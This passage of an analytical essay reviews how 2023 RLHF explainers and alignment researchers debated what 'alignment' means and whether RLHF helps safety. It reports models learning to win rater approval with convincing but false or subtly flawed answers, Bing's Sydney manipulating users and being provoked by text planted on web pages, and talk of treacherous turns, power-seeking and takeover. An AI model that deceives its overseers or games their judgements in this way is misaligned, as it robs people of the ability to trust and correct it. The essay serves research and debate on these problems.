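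| Karpathy, May 2023 | Better answers than SFT gives | Word not used | Less varied output, unstable training | Neither, though he advises human oversight of products | Start with prompts; leave RLHF to specialists |
| Interconnects, mid-2023 | Changing style, filtering topics, removing odd output | Word not used | No subtle fact-checking, no new abilities | Raters' difficulty with facts, but no wider risk | Work on preference data; watch DPO |
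| Ahead of AI, September 2023 | More helpful and safer answers | The third stage of training | An elaborate procedure | Neither | Follow the alternatives, including DPO |
| *The Story of RLHF*, late 2023 or after | Output that users want | Output that matches "human desires" | Cost of data, conflicting criteria, instability, complexity | Quotes an old warning and praises its foresight | Read about the newer variants |

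### From "complex human values" to a stage of training

Hugging Face began by explaining that nobody can write a formula for good text, because a story should be creative, a factual passage should be true and a piece of code should run. OpenAI had started from much the same difficulty in 2017, when it warned that a slightly wrong goal could lead to dangerous behaviour. Lambert and his co-authors did not mention this danger. They wrote that developers had begun to use RLHF to align models trained on general text with "complex human values".

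That phrase overstates what the procedure does. Stuart Russell had used "values" to mean what a very capable machine would have to learn about people. The post describes only a reward model fitted to annotators' rankings of a chatbot's answers. In the lecture, according to a summary of the recording, Lambert talked about learning what is funny or ethical directly from people, and his example of failure was a chatbot that turns hateful. An engineer could easily have concluded that RLHF was an early solution to Russell's problem.

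The authors hedged by writing that models had only begun to align. They added that there would never be a clear line at which a developer could call a model complete, because the work concerns an "inherently human problem domain". That is true of any product with many users, and it doesn't indicate that some failures might be worse than others.

By mid-2023 Lambert's description was much humbler. In Interconnects he wrote that until the previous week he had answered "no one knows" when people asked why RLHF works. He now saw it as a transfer of style plus a filter on topics, with some "gentle bug squashing". To build the filter, developers collect requests that the model should turn down, pair whatever the model wrote with a stock refusal, and record the refusal as the better answer. Lambert suspected that companies checked this data by hand, since nobody knew how many automatic refusals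 a model could be trained on before it became unhelpful.

In Ahead of AI, Raschka listed three stages in making a chatbot: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and "Alignment". He explained that people commonly use this name for the last stage because its main purpose is to align the model with human preferences, and he said that it makes answers more helpful and safer. This accurately reported how engineers talked, but calling a training stage "Alignment" suggests that a model is fully aligned once it has completed that stage. OpenAI had called InstructGPT "far from fully aligned", which implied that work remained after training.

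Wolfe used "alignment" in two ways. He defined it as teaching a model to produce output that matches "human desires", and gave helpfulness, safety and factuality as typical criteria. He also wrote of a "misalignment" between supervised training, which optimizes the probability of text that people wrote, and the developers' goal, which is good text. This second usage came from the 2020 summarization paper. Wolfe presented RLHF as the cure for this misalignment, which it is almost by definition, because it trains on people's judgements of quality. Someone who learned the word from him and later saw it in a warning about very powerful AI might reasonably have wondered what problem remained.

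Goldberg mentioned "aligning" once, in brackets, as a name some people give to fine-tuning. Karpathy didn't use the word, and omitting it didn't make his explanation of the method any worse.

Engineers learning about RLHF could read that safety had motivated the research. An explainer written for them in May 2023, which Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* describes as widely read, quoted OpenAI's 2017 sentence about dangerous behaviour. It said that safety had been the reason for studying human preferences when OpenAI's main focus was robotics, and that the work attracted many more people after preferences turned out to improve products as well. This history is accurate, and more candid than OpenAI's own launch post for InstructGPT, but it puts the safety motive in the past. Readers could reasonably assume that safety was no longer a reason for the research once the method had become commercially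 useful.

Most of the explainers used "alignment" to mean making a good assistant and did not mention that the word had any other use. They seldom confused this goal with preventing catastrophe. The main exception is the Hugging Face post, which borrowed the language of that larger problem.

### Why comparing is easier than writing

Practitioners wanted to know why they should add a reward model and reinforcement learning when supervised fine-tuning is simpler. Karpathy's short answer, on a slide, was "It works better." He cited the InstructGPT comparisons, in which people preferred the results of RLHF, and a Berkeley team's ranking of chatbots. The top three, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, had all been trained with RLHF, and he believed the rest had been trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

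The InstructGPT comparisons are good evidence because they held the base model constant. The ranking is much weaker evidence because its top three chatbots came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also had stronger base models and more money for data than the other developers. The ranking might mostly reflect which companies were ahead, though a reader could take it as proof that RLHF separates good chatbots from mediocre ones.

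Karpathy then offered the reason that judging an answer is easier than writing one, though he said the field had not agreed on an explanation. A contractor asked for a haiku about paper clips may write a bad one but can still pick the best of several. Comparisons therefore make better use of a person's judgement than demonstrations do. Raschka wrote, more cautiously, that ranking answers is likely to be simpler than writing them.

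Wolfe went further, arguing that the skill of the people who write the answers used in supervised training limits the model. In RLHF, he reasoned, the model writes the answers and people only choose between them, so it can produce better answers than any of them could have written. He supported this with a passage from Meta's Llama 2 paper, which makes the same claim about annotators and their "own writing competencies".

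This argument is sound when people can recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced, as with a haiku, but not when a flaw is hard to see, as with the hole in the repaired file-access function. Karpathy illustrated ranking with a program that checks whether a word is a palindrome. He warned the audience that such comparisons are very difficult and can take people hours, but he did not connect this with the haiku example he gave a few minutes later.

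Safety researchers had relied on the same asymmetry when they proposed debate as a way to help human judges, because they expected unaided human judgement to eventually fail. The explainers taught the asymmetry only as the reason RLHF works. Wolfe lists it as an advantage that a model can surpass its teachers while they can still grade it, but this is the situation in which the oversight problem becomes serious.

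### Truthfulness and the value of saying "I don't know"

Schulman and Goldberg gave a different reason for using reinforcement learning. Goldberg had wondered why imitation was not enough. One argument was that a question has many good answers, but supervised training penalizes a model for straying from the one in the data. He never found this convincing, because supervised training works well in practice. He found a second argument more convincing, that demonstrations show a learner only what is right. A learner who can try an answer and be told it is wrong is in a much stronger position, even with a careless teacher.

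The argument that persuaded him came from Schulman. Suppose a contractor writes the correct answer to a factual question, and the model trains on it. If the model already has the fact from pretraining, it learns to retrieve it. If it doesn't, it may memorize that one answer, which is harmless, or pick up the more general habit of answering confidently whether or not it has the fact. The Decoder reports Schulman's example, a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. The correct answer, "Solo", teaches a model with no information about the film to guess. The contractor can't avoid this, because nobody can tell which facts the model has.

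With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and gets a score. Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for declining to answer and a strongly negative one for a mistake. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering averages 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so declining is better. At 90%, answering averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so answering is better. The break-even point is 75%. This kind of training rewards a model for keeping track of its own uncertainty, which imitation never does. Goldberg admitted that such scores are hard to get right, and that a model might learn to say "I don't know" far too often.

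He claimed that the argument "provably holds". The criticism of supervised training does hold if the model generalizes as he describes, but the promise about reinforcement learning depends on a scorer who can tell a true answer from an invented one. A contractor in a hurry may give the full point to a convincing invention.

Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that the reinforcement learning step in the InstructGPT paper had made the model invent facts more often than the supervised model it started from. InstructGPT still invented facts about half as often as GPT-3, so the improvement must have come from the earlier steps. Lambert thought some of the confusion came from the word "hallucination", which people also used for repeated phrases, silly formatting and replies that ignore the last message. Raters catch those easily, so RLHF does reduce them. That doesn't show that RLHF makes a model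 more accurate, and Lambert listed subtle fact correction among the things people wrongly expect of it.

Schulman knew that ordinary RLHF did not supply the scores his argument needed. A reward model trained on rankings learns which of two answers is better, but rankings don't record by how much, so one bad line in a long program and a complete fabrication can look alike. Meta addressed part of this in Llama 2, as Ahead of AI explains. Its raters also marked the size of their preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and the training could subtract a margin from the gap between the two scores before computing the loss. For the earlier pair of answers, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. A margin of 1 reduces the gap to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margin reflects how strongly a rater prefers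 one answer, but the rater may still be wrong about the facts.

### Where the oversight problem did come up

The Decoder quotes Schulman as saying that RLHF relies on human approval, on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters often lack the information to check a statement. He thought that using AI models to help train other models was becoming necessary "because it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models". He was describing the oversight problem five months after ChatGPT's release. UC Berkeley EECS, which published the video of the talk, lists a chapter on "Scalable oversight", the usual name for research on helping people judge work that is too hard for them. The chapter lasts about three minutes in a talk of just over an hour.

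In his lecture, Schulman presented it as an open problem for making models accurate. In July he made much the same point in more general terms at a machine learning conference. The abstract of *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes the method as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

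Catastrophic risk came up only in an interview on the day of the Berkeley lecture, when Manke, a journalist at the university's news service, asked Schulman about it. He told her that OpenAI's safety team had first developed RLHF to get models "to actually listen to us". He considered misuse by people a present concern, though not a threat to humanity's existence. He thought it "quite unlikely" that a model with its own goals would make a treacherous turn and try to take over, because current models had no long-term goals and only learned to produce a single message that a reader would approve of. He found the arguments that this training could be dangerous anyway "a little far-fetched".

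This is the clearest separation of the aims in anything these seven explainers' authors said in 2023, and he offered reassurance with it. The reason he gave applied well enough to the chatbots of the time, but it does not apply to a system that works alone on long tasks. Approval from a reader was also the very signal he had just told his audience not to trust too far.

Some of the audience welcomed the lecture as a relief from talk of danger. Jim Fan, an AI researcher at the chip company Nvidia, recommended it on Twitter in May 2023 and told people to watch it instead of "fear-mongering videos on YouTube". One tweet proves little about practitioners in general, but it does show that someone who knew the field well could hear a talk that included the oversight problem and consider it a talk about engineering.

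Wolfe came across the longer-term worry by reading the 2020 summarization paper, and he quoted in full its passage about the subtler mistakes of more powerful systems. He praised the researchers' foresight because their method had become standard and a building block for ChatGPT. He treated the passage as an early sign of a successful product, although the paper had presented it as a reason for more research into an unsolved problem.

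### What the explainers got right

The explainers were still useful guides to the method. In its first post on RLHF, Hugging Face covered reward-model exploitation and the penalty used against it. It also told readers that RLHF could be only as good as its human annotations, and that annotators often disagree, with no ground truth to settle their disagreements. It estimated that about 50,000 labelled comparisons would be enough for most purposes, but that even this many would probably cost more than a university laboratory could afford. It added that only one large general-purpose dataset, Anthropic's, was publicly available.

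Karpathy warned developers that RLHF models give less varied answers than their base models, a side effect that users had begun to notice, so he still used base models for jobs like inventing more names in the style of seven Pokémon names. His slide linked to a well-known post on LessWrong, a website where many AI safety researchers write. The post's author had already withdrawn its claim that RLHF caused the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002. Karpathy's observation about variety didn't depend on that case, but the link shows that a claim can spread without its correction.

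Interconnects has the most revealing description of the annotators' work. Lambert labelled a batch of comparisons himself every few months. By mid-2023 the task was to read two coherent answers of several paragraphs each and decide which was better, "normally based on style". Annotators seldom had time set aside to check facts, so they judged dates by instinct. Lambert also explained that reward models stall at 60% to 70% agreement with annotators because the annotators don't agree with one another much more often than that.

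This is the oversight problem as it appears in a single afternoon's work. Lambert concluded, as a builder would, that better preference data were the most important missing part. A safety researcher would have added that better data get harder to collect as the answers improve. Lambert came close to making that point himself when he wrote that the latest batch was very hard.

A product team can easily recognize limits of this sort, because it can measure disagreement, notice gibberish and count what it spends on annotation. The explainers tended to leave out the limit that draws no complaints because the person judging the output is satisfied with it.

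### What readers should do next

The advice varied widely, and nearly all of it was technical. Hugging Face recommended three code libraries, one of which could train models with 33 billion parameters, and described "huge swaths of unexplored design options", especially in the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Its reading list covered the main research papers, including Christiano's 2017 paper and a study of reward over-optimization. In the questions after the lecture, the speakers also recommended LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites that host safety research, where readers could find the larger meaning of alignment. They said that people there were quick to respond to newcomers.

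Interest soon focused on copying ChatGPT. Lambert subtitled a March 2023 version of his talk "Pathways to Open Reproduction of ChatGPT". In July he taught a tutorial at a leading machine learning conference with Dmitry Ustalov of Toloka, a company that supplies labelled data. They allotted about 45 minutes each to technique and data in their outline.

Karpathy advised most people not to attempt RLHF. In his slides he called supervised fine-tuning "achievable" and RLHF "research territory", and he told developers to first get everything they could out of GPT-4 with good prompts. In the spring of 2023, hardly any companies besides OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had RLHF in production. Lambert knew of no good open-source reward model, and he said the labelling firms were badly backlogged because so many people wanted to start. Most practitioners needed to understand RLHF only as a part of other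 companies' models, so misconceptions about it had little effect yet on what they built.

Karpathy also gave the only advice on how to use such models safely. He told developers to keep them to "low-stakes applications", always with human oversight, and to build assistants for people instead of systems that act alone. He cited ordinary faults: bias, invented facts, reasoning errors, and attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Someone worried about catastrophe would have given similar advice at the time. But Karpathy based his on what models could not yet do well, so a developer who accepted his reasons would relax the rule as the models improved.

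One listener published a list of things learned from the talk in June, also under the title *State of GPT* (2023). The list includes the stages of training, the hours of work behind each demonstration, the haiku argument, the loss of variety and several prompting techniques. It mentions that contractors follow instructions to be "helpful, truthful, harmless", but it has nothing about alignment or risk and leaves out the advice about low stakes. The list follows the emphasis of the talk. It comes from only one person, but such direct evidence of what a practitioner learned is rare.

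### The shoggoth with a smiley face

The one picture of danger that spread widely began as a joke. At the end of December 2022, as Lambert recounts, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew two shoggoths, monsters from a story H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931. Shoggoths are huge, shapeless and covered in temporary eyes. Another species breeds them as servants, but they slowly develop minds of their own and rebel. The first drawing stood for the base model GPT-3, and the second, for GPT-3 after RLHF, showed the same creature holding up a tiny smiley-face mask.

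On 5 February 2023 another user, anthrupad, turned the joke into a diagram of training. The creature now had the label "unsupervised learning", meaning pretraining. A small human face growing out of it stood for supervised fine-tuning, and a smiley on the end of the face stood for RLHF. Elon Musk tweeted a version that month and got about 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In March Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist then on OpenAI's board, used the drawing to explain training to a policy audience. The engineering explainer of May 2023 reprinted it, and the *New York Times* ran an article about it at the end of May.

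Many people took the picture as a warning that tuning is superficial, because the mask is small and the creature behind it is unchanged. The reference to Lovecraft added to the warning, since the creatures in his fiction were servants that turned on their masters. The engineering explainer gave the same picture a friendlier meaning. In its version, the base model is a monster because it was trained on the worst of the internet, from clickbait to conspiracy theories. Fine-tuning on better text makes it more or less socially acceptable, and RLHF then polishes it enough for customers to use. The problem is the quality of the training data, and each later stage of training improves the creature itself.

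Each reading is partly right. Karpathy put pretraining at 99% of the computation, and InstructGPT's developers had found that the base model could already answer some questions that it usually ignored. Both facts fit the view that later training mostly brings out what the model already has. Users easily got chatbots to drop their polite manner, which supports the warning. In an online discussion that Lambert summarizes, the writer Gwern noted that such tricks often work by replacing one persona with another, which suggests that training had left the other personas in place.

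But a small share of the computation can have a large effect. The loss of variety that Karpathy described affects even harmless tasks like making up names, which a mask over one part of the model's behaviour would not change. And taken literally, the warning makes sense only if there is somebody behind the mask. In a September 2022 essay, a writer called Janus had argued that a base model has no character of its own and can produce any character in its training text. The blogger Scott Alexander combined the two ideas in January 2023. He wrote that training punishes the bad characters until the model plays only one, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. By March, people on LessWrong were asking whether the shoggoth might be masks all the way down.

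Judging by the evidence of 2023, the drawing was a fair warning that a chatbot's good behaviour could slip, but it was not evidence of a hidden creature with plans. The product reading fairly explained why companies used RLHF, but it relied on the assumption that what customers see is what matters. The drawing also leaves out the raters. Viewers can see the monster, but the contractor who approves the faulty repair sees only a clear explanation and a passing test. An engineer could therefore have learned from the drawing that RLHF changes only a model's surface behaviour, without learning that RLHF depends on what human judges can notice.

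The shoggoth image has since become less closely tied to RLHF. A later podcast interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, promised to explain "how posttraining tames the shoggoth", which implies that training changes the model itself, whereas a mask only covers it. Lambert, who had shoggoth stickers at a conference party in December 2025, now thinks the picture is less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

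## December 2022 to 2023: alignment researchers dispute what RLHF shows

On 13 December 2022, the day Lambert taught RLHF to a live online audience, Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. Christiano, who had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work on alignment, worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make extremely cautious, inoffensive products, and that people would take these for the field's main achievements. Users who found the products irritating might then turn against alignment itself. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 10–20%, and thought it could be very bad if quarrels over company policy undermined the effort to prevent one.

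Christiano proposed separating the technique from its uses. He defined the technical problem as building an AI that tries to do what its designer wants. In his view, developers, customers and legislators should decide whether it writes sexual content or comments on politics, and solving the technical problem leaves them free to choose. By this definition ChatGPT was misaligned in a small way, because it made up facts and often defended them when challenged, which OpenAI did not want. Christiano therefore counted work on a chatbot's honesty as real alignment work, and as practice for the time when people can no longer check what a system tells them.

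The comments under the essay suggest that the confusion had already begun. One reader complained that alignment had become "forcing AI to express the correct politics", so quickly that no one noticed. Someone pointed out in reply that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT. Another reader described the anger when Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, and knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train an alternative. This is one anecdote, and the anger was about filtered data, not RLHF, but Christiano was worried about people who lump both together as censorship.

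A more serious objection was that an AI that does what its designer wants gives the designer power. If a few companies build all the capable systems, people have some reason to distrust the technique as well as the companies. Christiano answered that they should oppose the harmful uses, or AI development itself, because hoping that nobody can control AI is a poor way to limit anyone's power. His answer seems right, but in giving it he also concedes that the technique is less neutral in practice than in his definition.

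### Are present harms part of the same work?

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, soon wrote what he called a reply but not an objection. He accepted the warning about backlash but disputed the wider idea that work on existential safety (preventing catastrophes on the scale of extinction) is separate from work on the AI that people already use.

Casper argued that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, and that fixing them would teach useful lessons. Safe self-driving cars would need better ways to detect and handle unfamiliar situations, and a good recommender system would have to distinguish what people want from what they click on. Laws against discriminatory AI could later slow the release of dangerous systems. He also thought safety researchers were losing natural allies by dismissing such problems, and that this caused much more hostility to alignment than overcautious chatbots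 did. He based this on several recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the engineers who build AI saw many campaigners against bias as scolds, so safety researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance from the campaigners.

Christiano agreed with most of this but clarified that his own research was looking for ways to detect when a model reaches an answer by an abnormal internal route. He said anyone who judged that work as a way to prevent car crashes would find it bizarre and would rightly ask why he wasn't studying actual crashes. Casper doubted that a tool for finding dangerous hidden flaws would be useless on cars. Another researcher suggested that a test of whether a model is reporting what it believes might be useless on them, because a model that lies is able to tell the truth and doesn't, whereas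 a car that crashes is usually unable to drive safely.

That example is more helpful than the general argument because it shifts the question from dates to causes. Working on a present failure is good practice for preventing a future one if both have the same cause. This may be true of ChatGPT's tendency to defend claims it has made up, since raters reward confident answers they can't check, but it probably isn't true of a rule about which jokes to refuse.

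### The case against RLHF research, and Christiano's defence

Six weeks later Christiano responded to a more serious criticism. Other safety researchers had argued, for several reasons, that his work on RLHF had done more harm than good. He stood by his original reason for the work, which was that more ambitious methods such as debate depend on it.

The first was that RLHF makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers works nearly as well. He added that companies would have developed it anyway once they needed it. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He said that holding back improvements that make AI do what people want was like lobbying against a simpler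 tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular. He also argued that delay could backfire if people underestimated what AI could do and then caught up in a rush.

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen admired the defence but thought it only partly addressed the problem. He wrote that if ChatGPT had been as offensive as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, newspapers would still be covering AI on their inside pages. He compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, which are part of what makes the bomb worth having, since nobody would build one that went off at random.

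Critics also argued that RLHF hides problems. They said it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves bad behaviour that looks fine, so researchers lose the symptoms they would have studied. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He said they can also produce realistic examples of a model misleading people by training it to please a weak judge and having a stronger judge check the results. Wen and colleagues later did roughly this in the experiment on faulty programs described earlier. The experiment's flaws show that such examples are not easy to produce cleanly, but researchers could use the approach, as Christiano had said.

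A related charge was that RLHF creates false security, because developers who can cover up a problem won't look for a deeper solution. Christiano thought this was unreasonably optimistic about developers. Without RLHF they would use cruder patches, and superficial problems seldom drive anyone to a deep fix. His reply covers only developers, but a well-behaved product can also give other people false security. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, granted that superficially aligned models would fool some researchers and policymakers. He didn't think a boycott by safety researchers would prevent this, since a small amount of RLHF is enough to produce such a model.

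Christiano, the best-known inventor of RLHF, defended only some of the work done under its name. He wrote that readers should reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and that each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure. He wanted work on getting correct answers where human judges can't easily check them, on failures too rare or too serious to learn from by experience, and on models that seem to have information that their answers leave out. A cheaper way to train a pleasant chatbot would not qualify by itself.

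### A component or a plan

Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, thought people were arguing past each other because "Is RLHF good?" combined several questions. He thought only someone who had hardly tried would plan to build an artificial general intelligence with RLHF and unaided human judges. In his view, that plan faced both the oversight problem and the risk of catastrophes, such as a treacherous turn, that even perfect feedback would not rule out. But he expected most good plans to include RLHF, just as they would include backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network, which nobody calls an alignment plan.

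When Christiano was later asked how he would judge the danger from GPT-4, he said he would first test whether it could take over if it tried, and he thought it could not. Takeover seemed most plausible to him once people ran models as agents, with a computer carrying out the model's text as commands. He noted that people already commonly used GPT-4 this way, which weakened Schulman's reassurance in April 2023 that models only wrote single messages.

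Commenters on Shlegeris's post also discussed whether reinforcement learning is more dangerous than generating many answers and keeping the best. David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, argued that it is. He said that in ordinary writing, answers that look well reasoned tend to be well reasoned. Selecting among a model's natural answers preserves that connection, he argued, while reinforcement learning applies pressure that breaks it.

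Shlegeris replied with a mathematical result about the penalty for straying from the original model. If training reaches the best possible balance of reward and penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, as before. Suppose the SFT model writes the flawed and the careful file-access repair equally often, and mistaken raters have led the reward model to score them 2.0 and 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the trained model writes the flawed repair e^(1.5/0.5), or about 20, times as often as the careful one, which is 95% of the time. Picking the higher-scoring repair from four attempts by the original model gives the flawed one 94% of the time. The two methods do about equal damage here, because the mistake is in the scores.

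Real training may not reach that balance. Sam Marks and two colleagues described a case in which a model can only adjust how much it relies on a few fixed skills. Reinforcement learning then makes the model rely entirely on the most persuasive skill, even if that skill ignores the truth, while selecting the best of many answers keeps some of the truthfulness that normally accompanies persuasion. Marks doubted that this explained the failures seen in practice, since selection also goes wrong when pushed far enough. The theoretical question stayed open, but neither method can make up for a judge who prefers the wrong answer.

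### How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was incredulous at Christiano's claim that RLHF hardly affected profits. He replied that ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product to date, and that RLHF was about the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had as much effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI.

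Christiano attributed the reaction to ChatGPT more to the product than to the training. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for the public, much easier to try than an API for developers, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have produced a very similar reaction. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, so he thought it was fairer to compare text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. He had seen real but modest differences between the two.

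Another person in the discussion had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. A second noticed that ChatGPT kept track of longer conversations, but doubted that RLHF was the reason. A third suggested that reinforcement learning might add little to a model's good answers but prevent many more of its bad ones, which largely determine whether companies release it.

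In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that quarrelled with users and tried to manipulate them. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a natural experiment in which the next best method had produced something no company could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that even text-davinci-002 did not. Gwern added that Sydney read web pages, on which users were planting text to provoke it, and that scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to behaviour under deliberate abuse. Because Sydney's training method is uncertain and at least two other factors may have affected its behaviour, the case doesn't settle whether a company could sell a chatbot trained without RLHF.

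Text-davinci-003 may be the best evidence for Christiano's view, though neither side emphasized it. It was also trained with reinforcement learning and came out in the same month as ChatGPT, but it attracted far fewer users than the estimated 100 million who used ChatGPT in January 2023. RLHF was therefore not enough to make ChatGPT so popular. It may still have been necessary, if OpenAI would not have risked offering a less predictable model to everyone for free.

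The argument about money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano readily accepted that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had much data, but their estimates were closer than the tone of the exchange suggested.

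### Had companies corrupted the word?

Some safety researchers resented OpenAI's use of "alignment" for its products. In 2023 a writer on LessWrong said the goal of alignment is to keep AI from killing everyone, and expected people outside the labs to agree that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions is capabilities work. Christiano replied that the word had never meant only that. Stuart Russell and MIRI had both used it for something broader. He thought the safety community had caused much of the confusion by defining its terms badly. The writer retreated to the weaker claim that some of what OpenAI called alignment was not alignment.

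Christiano then proposed counting training as alignment if it makes a model follow instructions it already understands, and as a capability improvement if it teaches the model to understand them. The Codex team had made nearly the same distinction in 2021 when it separated misaligned models from incompetent ones.

InstructGPT does fairly well on this test, because its training made GPT-3 reliably use some abilities it already had. But in most cases nobody knows what a model could do before this training, and preference data don't record it. A rater who picks the better of two repairs can't tell whether the model produced the worse one because it lacked the ability to do better or because it was imitating careless work.

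Other critics denied that InstructGPT was more aligned than GPT-3. They argued that doing more tasks well was no evidence that its goals were closer to human values. A defender called RLHF progress because a reward learned from people can withstand more optimization than earlier reward functions before it leads to bad results. The critics saw it as merely a reward button for a person to press, one of the oldest ideas in the field, with no guidance on when to press it. Christiano's backflipping robot supports the defender, but the overtrained summarizer of 2020 shows how soon further optimization can make results worse.

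The charge that companies corrupted the word "alignment" is historically wrong, because the word had no single agreed meaning, though companies did popularize its easiest one. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, counted six problems that people called "the alignment problem", from preventing an AI takeover to making systems solve tasks as specified. Many mainstream researchers regarded progress on reliability as alignment work, while researchers concerned with catastrophe dismissed it as "safety-washed capabilities research". Grietzer asked each side to explain how progress on reliability bears on the risk of takeover. This is a better question than who gets to define the word, and a company that calls its product aligned can easily avoid it.

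### A catalogue of limits

By early 2023 the arguments were so scattered that one forum writer compiled a *Compendium of problems with RLHF* "to become less confused". The writer found Shlegeris's division into oversight problems and catastrophe problems too coarse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), published in July, was the most thorough catalogue. It reviewed more than 250 papers, partly to give "industry practitioners" a common understanding of problems that product teams knew about but seldom discussed publicly.

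They sorted the problems by the part of the process in which they arise. They called a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take something that is no longer RLHF. Their list has 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones:

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, such as mistakes from lack of time or care | 4, such as people's inability to judge difficult tasks well |
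| Reward model | 1, the difficulty and cost of evaluating it | 4, such as representing a diverse society with a single reward |
| Policy (the model in training) | 4, such as less varied output | 2, such as the tendency of optimal agents to seek power |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2, such as feedback data that shift as the policy changes | None |

One of their examples shows how comparisons can mislead even when raters are honest. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. On average the rater values B at 4, yet prefers A in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to those choices scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training favours A despite its lower average value.

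As evidence of the oversight problem, Casper and colleagues cited an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check AI-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. More careful raters would make fewer careless mistakes, but they still could not judge work beyond their understanding.

Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of problem is not sharp. They described the difficulty of representing a whole society as a limit of alignment in general. Their entry on power-seeking relies mostly on theory about ideal agents, and its chatbot example, a model that steers people away from hard questions, is hypothetical. Whether a problem is fundamental also depends on what counts as RLHF. If AI assistants help the raters, Christiano would see a natural extension of the method, while a strict reader might see a replacement. Casper and colleagues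 recommended such help, along with several independent safety measures, so that one could fail without the others failing too.

The forum post announcing the survey *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* was blunter about RLHF's history. It said RLHF was supposed to be a stepping stone to stronger techniques but had undergone "a sort of 'capabilities capture'", in which its contribution to performance outgrew its contribution to safety.

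### An empty word, or a product in disguise

Three months later, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) made a different criticism of the word "alignment" in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. In political theory, an empty signifier is a term that people can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. They argued that "alignment" works this way until somebody has to collect data and decide what to measure and who defines alignment.

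They proposed classifying any dataset by two questions. The first is whether it targets something broad, such as which answer is better, or specific traits, such as honesty. The second is whether its makers define the terms (prescriptive) or let raters interpret them (descriptive). Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness are specific and descriptive, because Anthropic named the traits but mostly left the crowdworkers to interpret them. A Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes is broad and descriptive. Its documentation equates votes with helpfulness, but nobody asked Reddit's users to vote on that basis.

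An engineer could apply the grid in an afternoon. Someone who downloads Anthropic's data to "align" a model would learn from it that "harmless" there means whatever a particular group of crowdworkers thought it meant. The grid has no place for catastrophic risk, which Kirk and colleagues mention in a footnote as one of many meanings of "alignment". For tasks that are hard to oversee, they recommend asking raters for broad preferences. This avoids false precision, but a rater who can't see a flaw in a program will miss it no matter how broad the question is.

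Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, wrote *The Artificiality of Alignment* as an outsider to the safety community. The essay appeared in Reboot, a publication she co-founded, after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. She argued that alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic was often "product development in disguise". She considered helpful, honest and harmless sensible goals for a chatbot that people will pay for, and joked that focus groups were the original reinforcement learning with human feedback. But she saw preventing extinction as a different task, and found it too convenient that the leading methods were so well suited to building a chatbot people would buy.

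Dai also thought these methods taught a chatbot to sound good. One principle used to train Anthropic's Claude was to choose the answer that "implies that the AI system only has desires for the good of humanity", which a model can do with the right words. This is the same oversight problem, though Dai had little patience with talk of superintelligence. She argued that catastrophe would require people to hand important decisions and resources to algorithms, and that excited warnings about AI's power encouraged them to do so.

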